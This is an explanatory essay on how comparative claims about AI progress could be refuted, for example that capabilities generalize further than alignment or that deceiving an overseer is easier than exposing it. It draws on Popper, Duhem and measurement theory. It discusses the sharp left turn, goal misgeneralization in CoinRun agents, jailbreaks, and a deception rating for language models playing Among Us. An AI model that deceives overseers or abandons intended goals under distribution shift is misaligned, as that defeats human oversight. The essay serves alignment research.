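# What could refute comparative and directional claims about AI progress

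## What relative claims about AI say, and what refuting one means

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often make comparisons, such as that models become capable faster than they become trustworthy, or that AI helps attackers more than defenders. These are relative claims, meaning claims that one quantity is larger than another, or changes more or faster. Most relative claims about AI are also directional, meaning they give the direction of a difference but not its size. Such claims affect decisions. For example, a company that expects its safety methods to keep up with its models has less reason to slow down than one that expects them to fall behind. Yet it is often hard to say what observations would show that such a claim is false.

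Two relative claims recur in the debate about AI safety. One compares an AI system's capability, which is how well it can do a task when it tries, with its alignment, which is how far it pursues what its developers or users intend. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, named as a central technical difficulty "the issue that capabilities generalizes better than alignment". Generalizing here means carrying over to situations unlike those in training. Later in the essay he added a condition, writing that capabilities generalize "further" than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize real well". He expects some AI system to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without explicit training for its most skilled feats, and its good behavior to prove shallow at the same moment. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

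The other claim is about deception and emerged the same year in an online discussion of the first. Some researchers hope to use AI to supervise AI. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge; in recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate the work of other AI systems. A defender of these methods granted that fooling people might turn out to be easier than helping them see through the deception, but did not find this obvious. A critic replied that such help can be the main line of defense only if helping is easier than fooling in approximately all cases, because a hostile system will target the cases where people are weak. The critic added that existing contests between deceivers and those who try to expose them make it very obvious that the exposing side will have no winning strategy in plenty of cases.

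The natural short form of that reply, "Deception is easier than detection," leaves out its claim that many bad cases exist. That claim would still hold if detection were found to be easier on average, or even in nine cases out of ten.

### What it takes to refute a claim

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the content of a scientific statement depends on what it rules out. "It will rain here tomorrow" is informative because it could turn out wrong, whereas "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is true whatever happens and so gives no information about the weather. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper called the possible observations that contradict a statement its potential falsifiers. A statement with more potential falsifiers gives us more information about the world.

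He also noticed an asymmetry that bears on the claim about deception. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no finite search refutes "there is a white raven somewhere", since the raven may be somewhere nobody has looked. "In plenty of cases the exposing side has no winning strategy" resembles the statement about the raven. Testing a hundred kinds of deception and catching every one would not refute it, unless people had agreed beforehand that those were the kinds that mattered. A modest number of counterexamples would refute the opposite claim, that helping is easier in approximately all cases, so the optimist has the harder statement to defend. That may be fair if a hostile system can seek out the weak spots, but the pessimist's statement is still harder to refute partly because of its logical form rather than the evidence for it.

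Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, raised a further difficulty in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), arguing that a failed prediction seldom refutes one hypothesis alone. One of his examples is a relative claim. Newton held that light consists of particles, and that water attracts them more strongly than air does and so speeds them up. His theory therefore predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, while the rival wave theory predicted that it travels more slowly. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water. Many physicists took this as the end of the particle theory. Duhem objected that the prediction also depended on other assumptions, among them Newton's account of how matter acts on the particles. Foucault's result showed that at least one hypothesis in the group was false, but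 not which one.

The logic is short. Let H be the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ the further assumptions, and O the observation that they jointly predict:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If the predicted observation O does not occur, then the claim H or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions A is false. Auxiliary assumptions are whatever a person needs, besides the claim itself, to derive a prediction from it. Every prediction depends on some, and a defender who blames one of them after a failed test may well be right. But a defender can name them early and test them separately, which leaves fewer of them to blame if the prediction fails.

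Soares addresses this problem in a note that he begins by asking whether his view is unfalsifiable. Language models can learn to answer moral questions about as well as they answer other questions, but this counts against his view only under the auxiliary assumption that answering moral questions measures alignment, which he rejects. He also expects systems to improve on various alignment measures before the sharp left turn, and he regards that improvement as a false comfort. He stated all this in advance, which is better practice than explaining the results away after they arrive. He did so partly to be able to point back to it when critics later asked him to change his mind.

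A falsification condition is a description, fixed before the data are seen, of the observations that would count against a claim. Soares is less definite about these than about the observations that would not count. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model. So could AI systems that pass certain thresholds of capability without any sharp left turn, though he does not name the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to be of use. He admits the "inconvenient property" of his position, that people who are skeptical now are likely to stay so until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is evidence everyone already has. The claim therefore does rule something out, but an observer in 2022 could not have told from the essay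 which result, in which year, would count against it.

### The parts of a relative claim

Foucault's experiment shows that a claim can be refutable without containing a number. "Light travels faster in water than in air" gives a direction but no size, and one good measurement contradicted it. One measurement was enough because both quantities were speeds, "faster" had a single meaning, and nobody could object that the wrong kind of water had been used or that the effect would appear in later decades.

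Claims about AI are rarely this specific. The table lists what a relative claim must specify before it rules anything out, along with some of the choices the two lead claims leave open.

| Part | "Capabilities generalize further than alignment" | "Fooling an overseer is easier than exposing the deception" |
|---|---|---|
| The two quantities | Is alignment a matter of knowing what people want, or of pursuing it? | Is the alternative to deceiving someone exposing a deception, or doing honest work? |
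| The relation between them | Higher level, smaller loss, or faster growth? | Easier on average, in most cases, or in some case that an attacker can find? |
| The scale: a measure on which both have a place | How much skill at programming equals a given amount of honesty? | Money, time, computing power, or chance of success? |
| The baseline: the point from which to count a gain, loss or gap | Results in training, an earlier model, or a human? | An overseer working alone, or one with AI assistance? |
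| The margin: the smallest difference that would matter | How large a gap makes a system dangerous? | How often must deception succeed before oversight is useless? |
| The domain | Slightly unfamiliar tasks, or whole new sciences? | Quick checks, or long reviews by informed critics? |
| The time | Now, or only after capability passes some level? | Today's systems, or every later generation? |

Several of the entries on deception have come up among researchers discussing whether AI could write proposals for alignment research. One view in that debate is that fooling the reader is obviously easier than writing something good in short evaluations, but that good work rapidly becomes easier in long evaluations, where equally well-informed critics point out holes, at least for some kinds of work. Whether someone with this view accepts that deception is easier therefore depends on the domain. Another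 claim from the same debate is that AI systems will probably be much better than humans at persuasion, relative to how good they are at alignment. This claim compares AI systems with humans, whereas the first view compares two tasks for the same system. An AI system could have its greatest advantage over people in persuasion even if honest work were the easier way for it to win approval in a given review.

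Leaving part of a claim open makes it harder to refute, because the claim becomes a family of claims, one for each way of filling in that part. Suppose a claim has three readings, and a test of each has an even chance of going against it. If the claim's defender picks one reading beforehand, the chance of a refutation is 1/2. If the defender can wait for the results and then adopt any reading that survived, the claim is refuted only if all three readings fail. If the tests are independent, the chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The readings of a single claim usually have a lot in common, so they will tend to fail together, and the real chance will be between 1/8 and 1/2. In Popper's terms, the potential falsifiers of the vague claim are only those observations that contradict every reading.

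A critic can also wait for the results, pick whichever reading failed and announce a refutation. On the same assumptions, the chance that this will succeed is 7/8. The remedy for both defenders and critics is to choose the reading before seeing the results. Popper counted changing definitions after a failed test among the standard ways of escaping refutation, and choosing the reading first works just as well against a critic who redefines a claim to refute it.

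### Readings of "generalizes further"

The relation in Soares's claim is where readers have diverged most. "Further" suggests distance, but distance along what?

The plainest interpretation is that capabilities work in more environments than alignment does. To test this, a researcher would list new situations and count those in which the system is still competent and those in which it still does what people intend.

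Another interpretation is retention, meaning that capability degrades less than alignment under distribution shift, when people test or use a system in situations unlike those in its training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives an argument that fits this reading. Smart agents often notice when they are being stupid and try to fix it, provided they can see that their actions aren't getting them what they want. They therefore tend to recover their skills in unfamiliar situations. This process doesn't tend to fix their alignment, because an agent with the wrong goal has no reason to see achieving it as a mistake.

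Range and retention are different ideas, though they sound alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer trains an assistant and measures its capability (the share of tasks it can complete) and its alignment (the share of requests in which it pursues what the user meant). In situations like those it was trained on, capability is 95% and alignment is 99%. The developer then tries ten new environments and counts a property as "working" wherever its figure stays above 50%. Capability drops to 60% in all ten. Alignment stays at 99% in seven and falls to 40% in the other three.

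Capability works in ten environments and alignment in seven, so the claim passes on the range reading. But capability has fallen by 35 percentage points, while alignment averages about 81% over the ten environments, a fall of about 18 points. If a point of one is worth a point of the other, which is a large assumption, alignment has lost only about half as much, and the claim fails on the retention reading. Although the example contains no measurement errors, a pessimist could report these data as a confirmation and an optimist could report them as a refutation, without either misstating a figure.

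Optimists and pessimists sometimes talk past each other on this point. Optimists often argue that a robust motive to be helpful can guide a system in a very wide variety of situations, including many in which it lacks the skill to succeed. Pessimists respond by asking whether the motive would survive as the system keeps revising its ideas and its picture of the world. These positions are compatible, because a motive can apply in every situation while the system has it, and the system can still lose it later.

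Another reading of the claim has little to do with comparing two properties that a system already has. It emerged in October 2023 in the comments on *New roles on my team* (2023), Ajeya Cotra's notice of technical AI safety jobs at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. An independent researcher wrote that applying seemed pointless because the team would probably not share the researcher's view of the alignment problem, in which it was pretty clear that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Another commenter asked what that meant.

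The researcher attempted two answers. The first was that the universe is lawful, so all data, even inaccurate data, carry information about the same arithmetic and physics, while human values are complex and arbitrary, and the data do not converge on them in the same way. The second was that developers train systems in separate domains and so instill only stand-ins for the values they want, and that these stand-ins will fail once a system can chain its actions across many domains.

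The questioner then saw the source of the confusion. The slogan had sounded like a claim that accurate beliefs and useful strategies will work in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness, which the two answers did not establish. They supported a claim about the default outcome of training: an AI system given human feedback on diverse tasks, in the hope that it will acquire both general abilities and robust alignment, will acquire only the abilities. The researcher agreed that this summary was accurate, as far as they could tell.

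So the two had been using one sentence to make two claims that different evidence would refute. If a laboratory made an unusual effort and produced a system that stayed honest in every environment anyone tried, including several in which its skills broke down, that would refute the range reading. It would not refute the default reading, which concerns what happens without the unusual effort. If a laboratory instead trained twenty systems with ordinary human feedback, and all twenty were robustly aligned in eight of ten new environments while their abilities carried over to all ten, the result would fit the range reading but count strongly against the default reading. Testing the default reading requires looking at many training runs, because one finished model, however thoroughly examined, shows the result of only one run.

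Soares's essay supports more than one of these readings. In its main illustration, a fictional team trains its AI to accept shutdown and avoid needless damage, with every sign of success, until the system's capabilities quickly improve outside the training distribution "while the alignment falls apart". This is a strong claim about retention, because capability improves while alignment declines, rather than just declining less. His explanation is a claim about defaults. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think well, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's objectives toward the ones its developers prefer. The explanation may be a good reason to expect what happens in the illustration, but the two claims are separate, and evidence against one may not refute the other.

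Another exchange, about the reverse claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, brought out yet another meaning. An objector pointed to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A jailbroken model keeps its abilities but not its good behavior, which seems to show clearly that capabilities hold up better. The defender replied that many jailbreaks are misuse by people rather than misalignment, and that the claim was only that learning human values is easier than acting effectively in the world. The defender thus rejects the auxiliary assumption that the observation measures alignment, as Soares does from the opposite side with moral questions.

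The reply was that "generalizes further" instead means getting more of a thing for less work. The defender accepted this definition but drew the opposite conclusion: alignment takes less work than capability, because text about human values is plentiful and models take much of their character from their data. A jailbreak proves little on this reading, since alignment could be easy to instill and also easy to break. The effort reading of Soares's claim would be false if developers reached a given level of alignment in new situations with less data and effort than the same level of capability takes. The retention reading could still be true in that case, as long as further shifts then wore alignment away faster than capability.

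The two sides agreed on the relation but still disagreed, because they had different quantities in mind. The objector argued that learning what humans value is just part of learning about reality, whereas alignment is a tendency to bring about states of the world that humans would find good. The defender answered that the data shape what a model tries to do as well as what it knows. Suppose a model learned, after very little training, to predict people's moral judgments almost perfectly, but ignored them whenever it acted. If alignment means knowledge of human values, this model shows that alignment can take little training. If alignment means pursuing what people intend, the model has almost no alignment, and its accurate predictions count as capability.

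## Why two quantities need a common scale

In the invented example of the ten environments, alignment lost only about half as much as capability, if a percentage point of one is equivalent to a percentage point of the other. Nothing in the example justified that assumption. Comparing the two losses requires a common scale. Psychologists have long argued about a simpler version of this problem, which involves a single quantity that nobody can observe directly. Their results also apply to AI, although having two quantities makes the problem worse.

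### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

To measure things is to assign numbers to them so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. Usually more than one assignment does this. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) classifies scales by how much freedom they leave in choosing the numbers.

Weight has a ratio scale, where only the unit is arbitrary, so converting kilograms to pounds means multiplying by a constant. Everyday temperature has an interval scale, where the zero is arbitrary too, so converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes a multiplication and then an addition. Mineral hardness has only an ordinal scale. Mineralogists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and any numbers in the right order will do. Replacing one such set of numbers with another is a monotone transformation, which keeps the order of values but may change the distances between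 them.

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. Suppose the temperature peaked at 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the same peaks are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. "Today's maximum was 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, and no fact about the weather makes either scale the correct one. The ratio of two temperature differences, however, is the same on both scales. If three days peak at 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

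In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson applies the rule to scale-free sentences, which mention no unit. Such a sentence has a truth value only if all its scale-specific versions are true together or false together. "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" meets this condition because it is true in inches exactly when it is true in centimeters. "Ada is three taller than Boris" fails it because she could be three inches taller but not three centimeters taller. "Capabilities generalize further than alignment" is also scale-free, so whether it has a truth value depends on which scales are permissible for capability and for alignment.

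Nobody has settled which type of scale suits each attribute of AI. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, treats a model's leaderboard rank as ordinal, and its training time, energy use and number of parameters as ratio-scaled. Perrier also gives a hypothetical example in which a capability score has an interval scale because it comes from item response theory, a statistical method that infers ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. But Perrier calls finding the right type of scale for each attribute a major theoretical challenge. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) goes a little further and considers a ratio scale for ability. It grades test items by their complexity, as calculated with a reference model. If the resulting abilities had a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply all of them by the same factor. The paper compares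 the abilities of twelve language models in this way, but only to check whether a ratio scale is possible.

### Loss of memory and loss of recall

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus saw colleagues drawing conclusions about memory that their data could not support. Mayo-Wilson illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Two groups see five random letters and try to recall them after about 5 seconds and again after about 20. The groups differ in some way, such as the instructions they received. The recall rate falls by about 0.25 in group A and by about 0.08 in group B between the two tests. This difference does not by itself show that group A forgets faster.

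But the psychologist wants to know about memory strength and can observe only the recall rate. Suppose recall rises steeply with memory strength at first and then flattens, because people with strong memories already recall nearly everything. Group B has the higher scores, so it is on the flat part of the curve, where a large loss of memory strength barely lowers recall. Group A is on the steep part. On the curve Mayo-Wilson draws, the underlying losses are 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Group B has therefore lost 50% more memory strength than group A, even though its recall fell by only a third as much.

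*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrates this with four possible curves relating recall to the underlying information, all of which fit the same recall data. On the straight line and one of the bent curves, the group with the larger drop in recall also lost more information. On another bent curve, both groups lost the same amount, and on the last, the group with the larger drop in recall lost less. Most theories of memory were compatible with all four curves, because they required only that more memory means better recall.

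Loftus thought the data could still show that one group remembers better overall and that memory declines with time, since both conclusions hold on any increasing curve. Only the comparison between the two groups' declines depends on the curve. In Mayo-Wilson's account, if memory strength has an interval scale, a change of unit multiplies both losses by the same factor, so which loss is larger doesn't depend on the unit. The recall rates show which is larger if recall is a linear function of memory strength.

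Partial knowledge of the curve can also help. If the curve flattens steadily toward the top, each point lost there reflects a larger loss of the underlying attribute. A group that starts higher and loses more points must therefore have lost more of the attribute. If the higher-scoring group loses fewer points, it may have lost either more or less of the attribute than the other group.

### Removable and crossover interactions

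Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when the effect of a delay on recall depends on the group. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use a drive of 100 kilometers to illustrate how such a comparison can depend on the scale. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometers per hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The increases in speed are equal but the time savings are not, even though speed and travel time both measure how fast the car went.

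An interaction is removable if some monotone transformation of the scale makes it disappear. Crossover interactions, in which the order of the groups or the direction of an effect reverses, survive every monotone transformation. Suppose group A falls from 90 to 60 on some test while group B falls from 85 to 70. A starts above B and ends below it, so A's fall covers all of B's and extends beyond it at both ends. However we stretch or shrink parts of the scale, A's loss remains larger. If A instead falls from 60 to 40 while B falls from 90 to 80, the two ranges do not overlap, and stretching the upper part of the scale far enough will make B's loss larger.

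Few researchers seem to notice the difference. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed graphs of made-up experiments to 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors, and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about the underlying psychological process. Only four correctly identified the removable interaction. The same team reviewed the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant interactions. They classed only four as nonremovable, though they had to judge nearly half of the 66 by eye because the articles left out the necessary tests.

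Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that interactions can appear or vanish with the choice of scale when outcomes are binary, or when scores have a floor and a ceiling. A typical AI benchmark has both features, since a model passes or fails each item and the average cannot fall below 0% or exceed 100%. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as if they had an interval scale. The paper warns that this can systematically reverse estimated effects, and that collecting more data will not correct the error.

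### An invented test of an AI assistant

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on familiar tasks and then under distribution shift. Its success rate falls from 90% to 80%, and the share of requests in which it behaves as the user intended falls from 99% to 95%. Did capability or alignment hold up better?

| Measure of loss | Capability, 90% to 80% | Alignment, 99% to 95% | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
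| Percentage points | 10 | 4 | Capability |
| Share of the original successes | 11% | 4% | Capability |
| Growth in failures | Twofold, from 10% to 20% | Fivefold, from 1% to 5% | Alignment |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 1.65 | Alignment |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For capability, the odds fall from 9 (90/10) to 4 (80/20), so the log-odds fall by ln 9 − ln 4 ≈ 0.81. For alignment, the odds fall from 99 (99/1) to 19 (95/5), so the log-odds fall by ln 99 − ln 19 ≈ 1.65.

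All four measures are useful. Percentage points give the number of extra bad outcomes per hundred requests. Growth in failures matters to someone who hired enough staff to handle one incident per hundred requests and now gets five. Log-odds suit models of testing in which success depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty. In the simplest of these models, a fall in the success rate from 99% to 98% requires a drop in ability between six and seven times as large as a fall from 90% to 89% does.

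Each measure is also a difference on some increasing function of the same percentages, so we can't choose between them by preferring neat statistics. Wagenmakers and colleagues consider a case in which converting to log-odds removes an interaction, and argue that the patterns on other plausible scales are still just as valuable. They recommend trying several plausible scales and putting more trust in results that appear on all of them, but the measures compared here give conflicting results.

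The same problem arises in the ten environments from the earlier example, where capability fell from 95% to 60% in all ten, while alignment stayed at 99% in seven and fell to 40% in three. In log-odds, capability fell by 2.54. Alignment fell by more than that, 3.13, if the developer averages the ten environments before converting to log-odds, but by only 1.50 if the developer converts each environment before averaging. So even two people who agree to use log-odds can disagree about which quantity fell more, depending on when they take the average.

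### Two attributes that can be rescaled separately

Loftus's two groups are both measured on memory, so a change of scale affects all four measurements. Capability and alignment are different attributes, so a researcher can rescale one without rescaling the other.

Suppes and Zinnes give the example of a statement that every person's weight plus height comes to the same number. If the sums match when weight is in kilograms, they will in general no longer match when weight is in pounds and the unit of height stays the same. The statement therefore has no truth value, even though weight and height both have ratio scales. The same is true of a statement that a person's weight is greater than their height.

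Let x₀ and x₁ be capability before and after a shift, and y₀ and y₁ be alignment before and after. Let f and g be permissible scales for the two attributes. "Capability held up better than alignment" then means that capability's loss was smaller:

f(x₀) − f(x₁) < g(y₀) − g(y₁).

If both attributes fell, both sides of the inequality are positive. Changing the unit for alignment multiplies the right-hand side by some positive number k. The inequality is true if k is large enough and false if k is close enough to zero, so whether the claim is true depends on the choice of units.

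This argument relies only on a change of units, which even a ratio scale permits. An interval scale for memory would have been enough to answer Loftus's question, but separate interval scales for capability and alignment would not be enough to compare the two.

A crossover also can't show which of two different attributes fell more. In the earlier example, one score fell from 90 to 60 and the other from 85 to 70. Because both measured the same attribute, the first loss was certainly larger. If the first score instead measures capability and the second alignment, the comparison depends on the units. Recording alignment in units a third of the size makes it fall from 255 to 210, a loss of 45 against capability's 30, and the lines no longer cross. They crossed before because both attributes were written as percentages. A 90% success rate is higher than an 85% rate of aligned behavior only in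 the sense that 90 is a larger number than 85.

Ratio scales let us compare proportional losses, because these have no units. If a new car model is 10% lighter and 5% shorter than the old one, it has lost a larger share of its weight than of its length, whatever units are used. Capability and alignment could be compared this way if each had a ratio scale, but Perrier's examples of ratio scales are quantities such as training time and energy. A true zero isn't enough to make percentage scores comparable, because the failure rate has a true zero too. In the invented test, capability had the larger proportional fall in successes but alignment had the larger proportional rise in failures, so the result depends on whether successes or failures are counted.

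What does survive is the direction in which each quantity changed. If f is increasing, f(x₁) is below f(x₀) exactly when x₁ is below x₀, whatever happens to the scale for alignment. A positive loss is larger than a loss of zero, or a gain, in any units. This yields a sign test for the claim that A holds up better than B:

| Change in A | Change in B | Result for "A holds up better than B" |
|---|---|---|
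| Holds or rises | Falls | True on every pair of scales |
| Falls | Holds or rises | False on every pair of scales |
| Falls | Falls | Depends on the scales |
| Rises | Rises | Depends on the scales |

Therefore, if A falls while B stays the same or rises, the claim "A holds up better than B" is false on any scale. In seven of the ten invented environments, capability fell and alignment did not change. This refutes the claim that capability holds up better in every environment. It does not refute the claim that capability holds up better on average, because both averages fell.

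In Soares's illustration of the sharp left turn, capability improves while alignment breaks down. This can be tested without a common scale because the two move in opposite directions. The milder claim that both degrade but alignment degrades more is neither true nor false until someone specifies a scale for comparing the two declines.

The sign test still requires the auxiliary assumption that a higher score means more of the attribute, which Soares denies when the score comes from answers to moral questions. The test is also limited when scores reach a ceiling. Loftus's argument assumes that no rate is exactly 0 or 1, and a system that behaves well in 100% of cases before and after a shift may have become less aligned in a way that the evaluation was too easy to reveal. Wagenmakers and colleagues put results in which one group does not change at all in a separate category, "borderline nonremovable".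 Failing to detect a change does not establish that there was none, especially near a ceiling. A rise in B is therefore better evidence than no change in B, which a researcher can establish only with a margin for how small a change counts as none.

Capability may also lack a single direction. Perrier points out that one system can beat another on some tasks and lose on others, in which case no single ranking holds across all of them. Similarly, if a shift improves a system's programming but worsens its planning, whether its capability fell depends on how much weight each skill receives. Naming the skill in advance avoids this problem but makes the claim narrower.

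### Whether scales restrict statistics

Some statisticians think that worrying about scales is a mistake. Their best-known argument is Frederic Lord's comic story *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), in which a retired professor sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The numbers are only labels, but the first-year students complain that theirs are too low, and the professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician starts averaging the numbers. When the professor protests that nobody can add labels, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The 1,600 numbers the students bought have a mean of 50.3, compared with 54.3 for all the numbers put into the machine, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

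The conclusion is sensible, but it seems to come from arithmetic that the type of scale forbids. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the test was about the machine that gave out the numbers, not about the players. The numbers have no order as labels for players, but the statistician used them to conclude that someone had tampered with the machine so that it gave out low numbers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom show that this bias has an interval scale and that the mean measures it. They also note that Lord conceded the main point a year later. Conclusions about an ordinal property that must not depend on the choice of scale call for nonparametric statistics, such as tests based on ranks.

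Other critics object on practical grounds. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that real data do not always fit neatly into these types. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, finds the division between ordinal and interval scales too coarse and the usual rules too restrictive. That seems right for a single attribute. A researcher may have good reason to think that a test does not badly distort distances, without being able to show that every point represents the same amount. But knowing about distances within capability or within alignment does not supply the missing exchange rate between the two.

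Mayo-Wilson takes a position between the "libertarians", who think measurement theory places essentially no limits on statistics, and the "bureaucrats", who think the type of scale determines which tests are allowed. Suppose a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7, and men average 3.2 while women average 2.1. A standard test can show, without any theory of scales, that the two groups answer differently. But the executive presumably cares about something else, such as how dissatisfied people are or whether they will leave, and inferring that from the ratings requires a further assumption.

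The same division applies to the invented AI test. A developer can use ordinary statistics to establish that success fell by 10 points and aligned behavior by 4, and libertarians are right that nothing about scales undermines those figures. But concluding that "alignment holds up better than capability" requires assuming that the two drops can be compared on a common scale. A larger sample would make the 10 and the 4 more precise without testing that assumption.

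A weak scale can still support some strong conclusions. In another of Mayo-Wilson's examples, two teams run a race and the officials record only the order of finish, not the times. If every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team must still have the faster average time. The sign test likewise gives an answer only when the data happen to fall into a clear enough pattern.

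### When the score itself is what matters

All this assumes that the score stands for something else, and sometimes it doesn't. A reviewer told Wagenmakers and colleagues that some facts about scores are worth knowing in themselves, such as that older people forget more than younger people in the week after learning something. They agreed, and objected only to assuming that an interaction in the observed data also holds for the hidden process. Mayo-Wilson likewise accepts that recall rates could be of interest in themselves, for instance if they predict how well people do on other important tasks.

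Some people who use AI are in this position. Suppose a company will send the assistant from the invented test 1,000 unfamiliar requests a month, and wants to know whether the shift adds more failed tasks or more cases of unintended behavior. If the test rates carry over, it can expect about 100 extra failures and 40 extra cases of unintended behavior. The company asked about numbers of incidents, so percentage points are the right measure, even if log-odds rank the two increases differently. A month of records could then refute the claim that the shift adds more failures than cases of unintended behavior.

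The answer applies only to those requests and that assistant. It does not establish which increase is worse for the company, since one unintended action might do more harm than a dozen failed tasks. It also does not show that alignment is more robust than capabilities, or that the order would be the same for a harder set of requests or a later model. People who argue about whether capabilities generalize further than alignment usually want broader conclusions like these, and for those the count of incidents is again only an indicator.

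## Ways to put two abilities on one scale

Besides counting incidents, there are at least five ways to put two abilities on a common scale. Researchers developed most of them for other purposes, and each depends on assumptions that someone who dislikes the result can dispute.

### One test with two scores

The most direct method is to give a system one test and score it twice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, and only the coin gave a reward. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

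For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place. The trained agent still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. During training, going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

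One study recorded how often a game-playing agent failed in each of two ways. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a goal failure, it reaches the end but misses the coin. Both rates are shares of runs, so they can be compared without deciding how much skill equals a given amount of the right goal.

However, the team counted capability failures on levels like those in training and goal failures on levels with a moved coin. The agent still reached the end of the new levels, so it can't have lost much skill, and that is enough for a demonstration. Comparing the sizes of the two losses would require both scores from the same levels.

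Pursuit of the goal is also hard to score, because a player who runs right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a player that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points plausibly came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A "goal" score can therefore rise because an agent has become more skilled, even if its goal is as wrong as before.

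Someone also has to say what the intended goal was. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem about 89% of the time. This choice is a failure if the developers meant the agent to find lines and a success if they meant it to find yellow things, and nothing in the training favored either goal.

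The choice of shift can matter more than the scoring. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues show that the agent's competence in CoinRun breaks down when they change the contrast of the picture instead of moving the coin. The same game and training method can therefore produce a goal failure or a capability failure, depending on what the tester changes.

The test is also lopsided, because it can show skill outlasting the goal but has no good way to show the goal outlasting the skill. In the formal definition, a run counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions. Langosco and colleagues checked this in a small grid world. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while the path of an agent that had lost its way had a probability of only 0.067.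 An agent that can't act competently therefore shows no goal that the test can score. The test could still refute the claim that skill always lasts longer, by showing that both survived.

### A game with a rating for each role

Deception and detection can be compared differently, because a deceiver and a detector can play against each other. The Elo system, best known from chess, infers playing strength from wins and losses. If players i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, then

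P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

Equal ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention, as is the usual starting rating of 1500. The formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength and sets the chance of winning to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Apart from these conventions, an Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged.

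Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* (2025) applied this to a game in which two hidden impostors try to kill five crewmates without getting voted out. Each of 18 language models received a deception rating for its games as an impostor and a detection rating for its games as a crewmate. All ratings started at 1500. After each game, an impostor's rating changed by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1500 that beat a crew with an average rating of 1500 therefore rose to 1516.

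It is tempting to conclude that a model with a deception rating of 1600 and a detection rating of 1500 is better at deceiving than at detecting. But the rules may favor impostors. If the designers gave the crew less time to talk, impostors would probably win more often and their ratings would rise, though no model had become a better liar. For unfair games of this kind, *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives a version of the formula that multiplies the favored player's strength by a constant. On the Elo scale, that amounts to adding a fixed number of points, h:

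P(deceiver i beats detector j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Tⱼ − Dᵢ − h)/400)).

Here D is a model's deception rating, T is its detection rating, and h is the advantage that the rules give to the deceiver.

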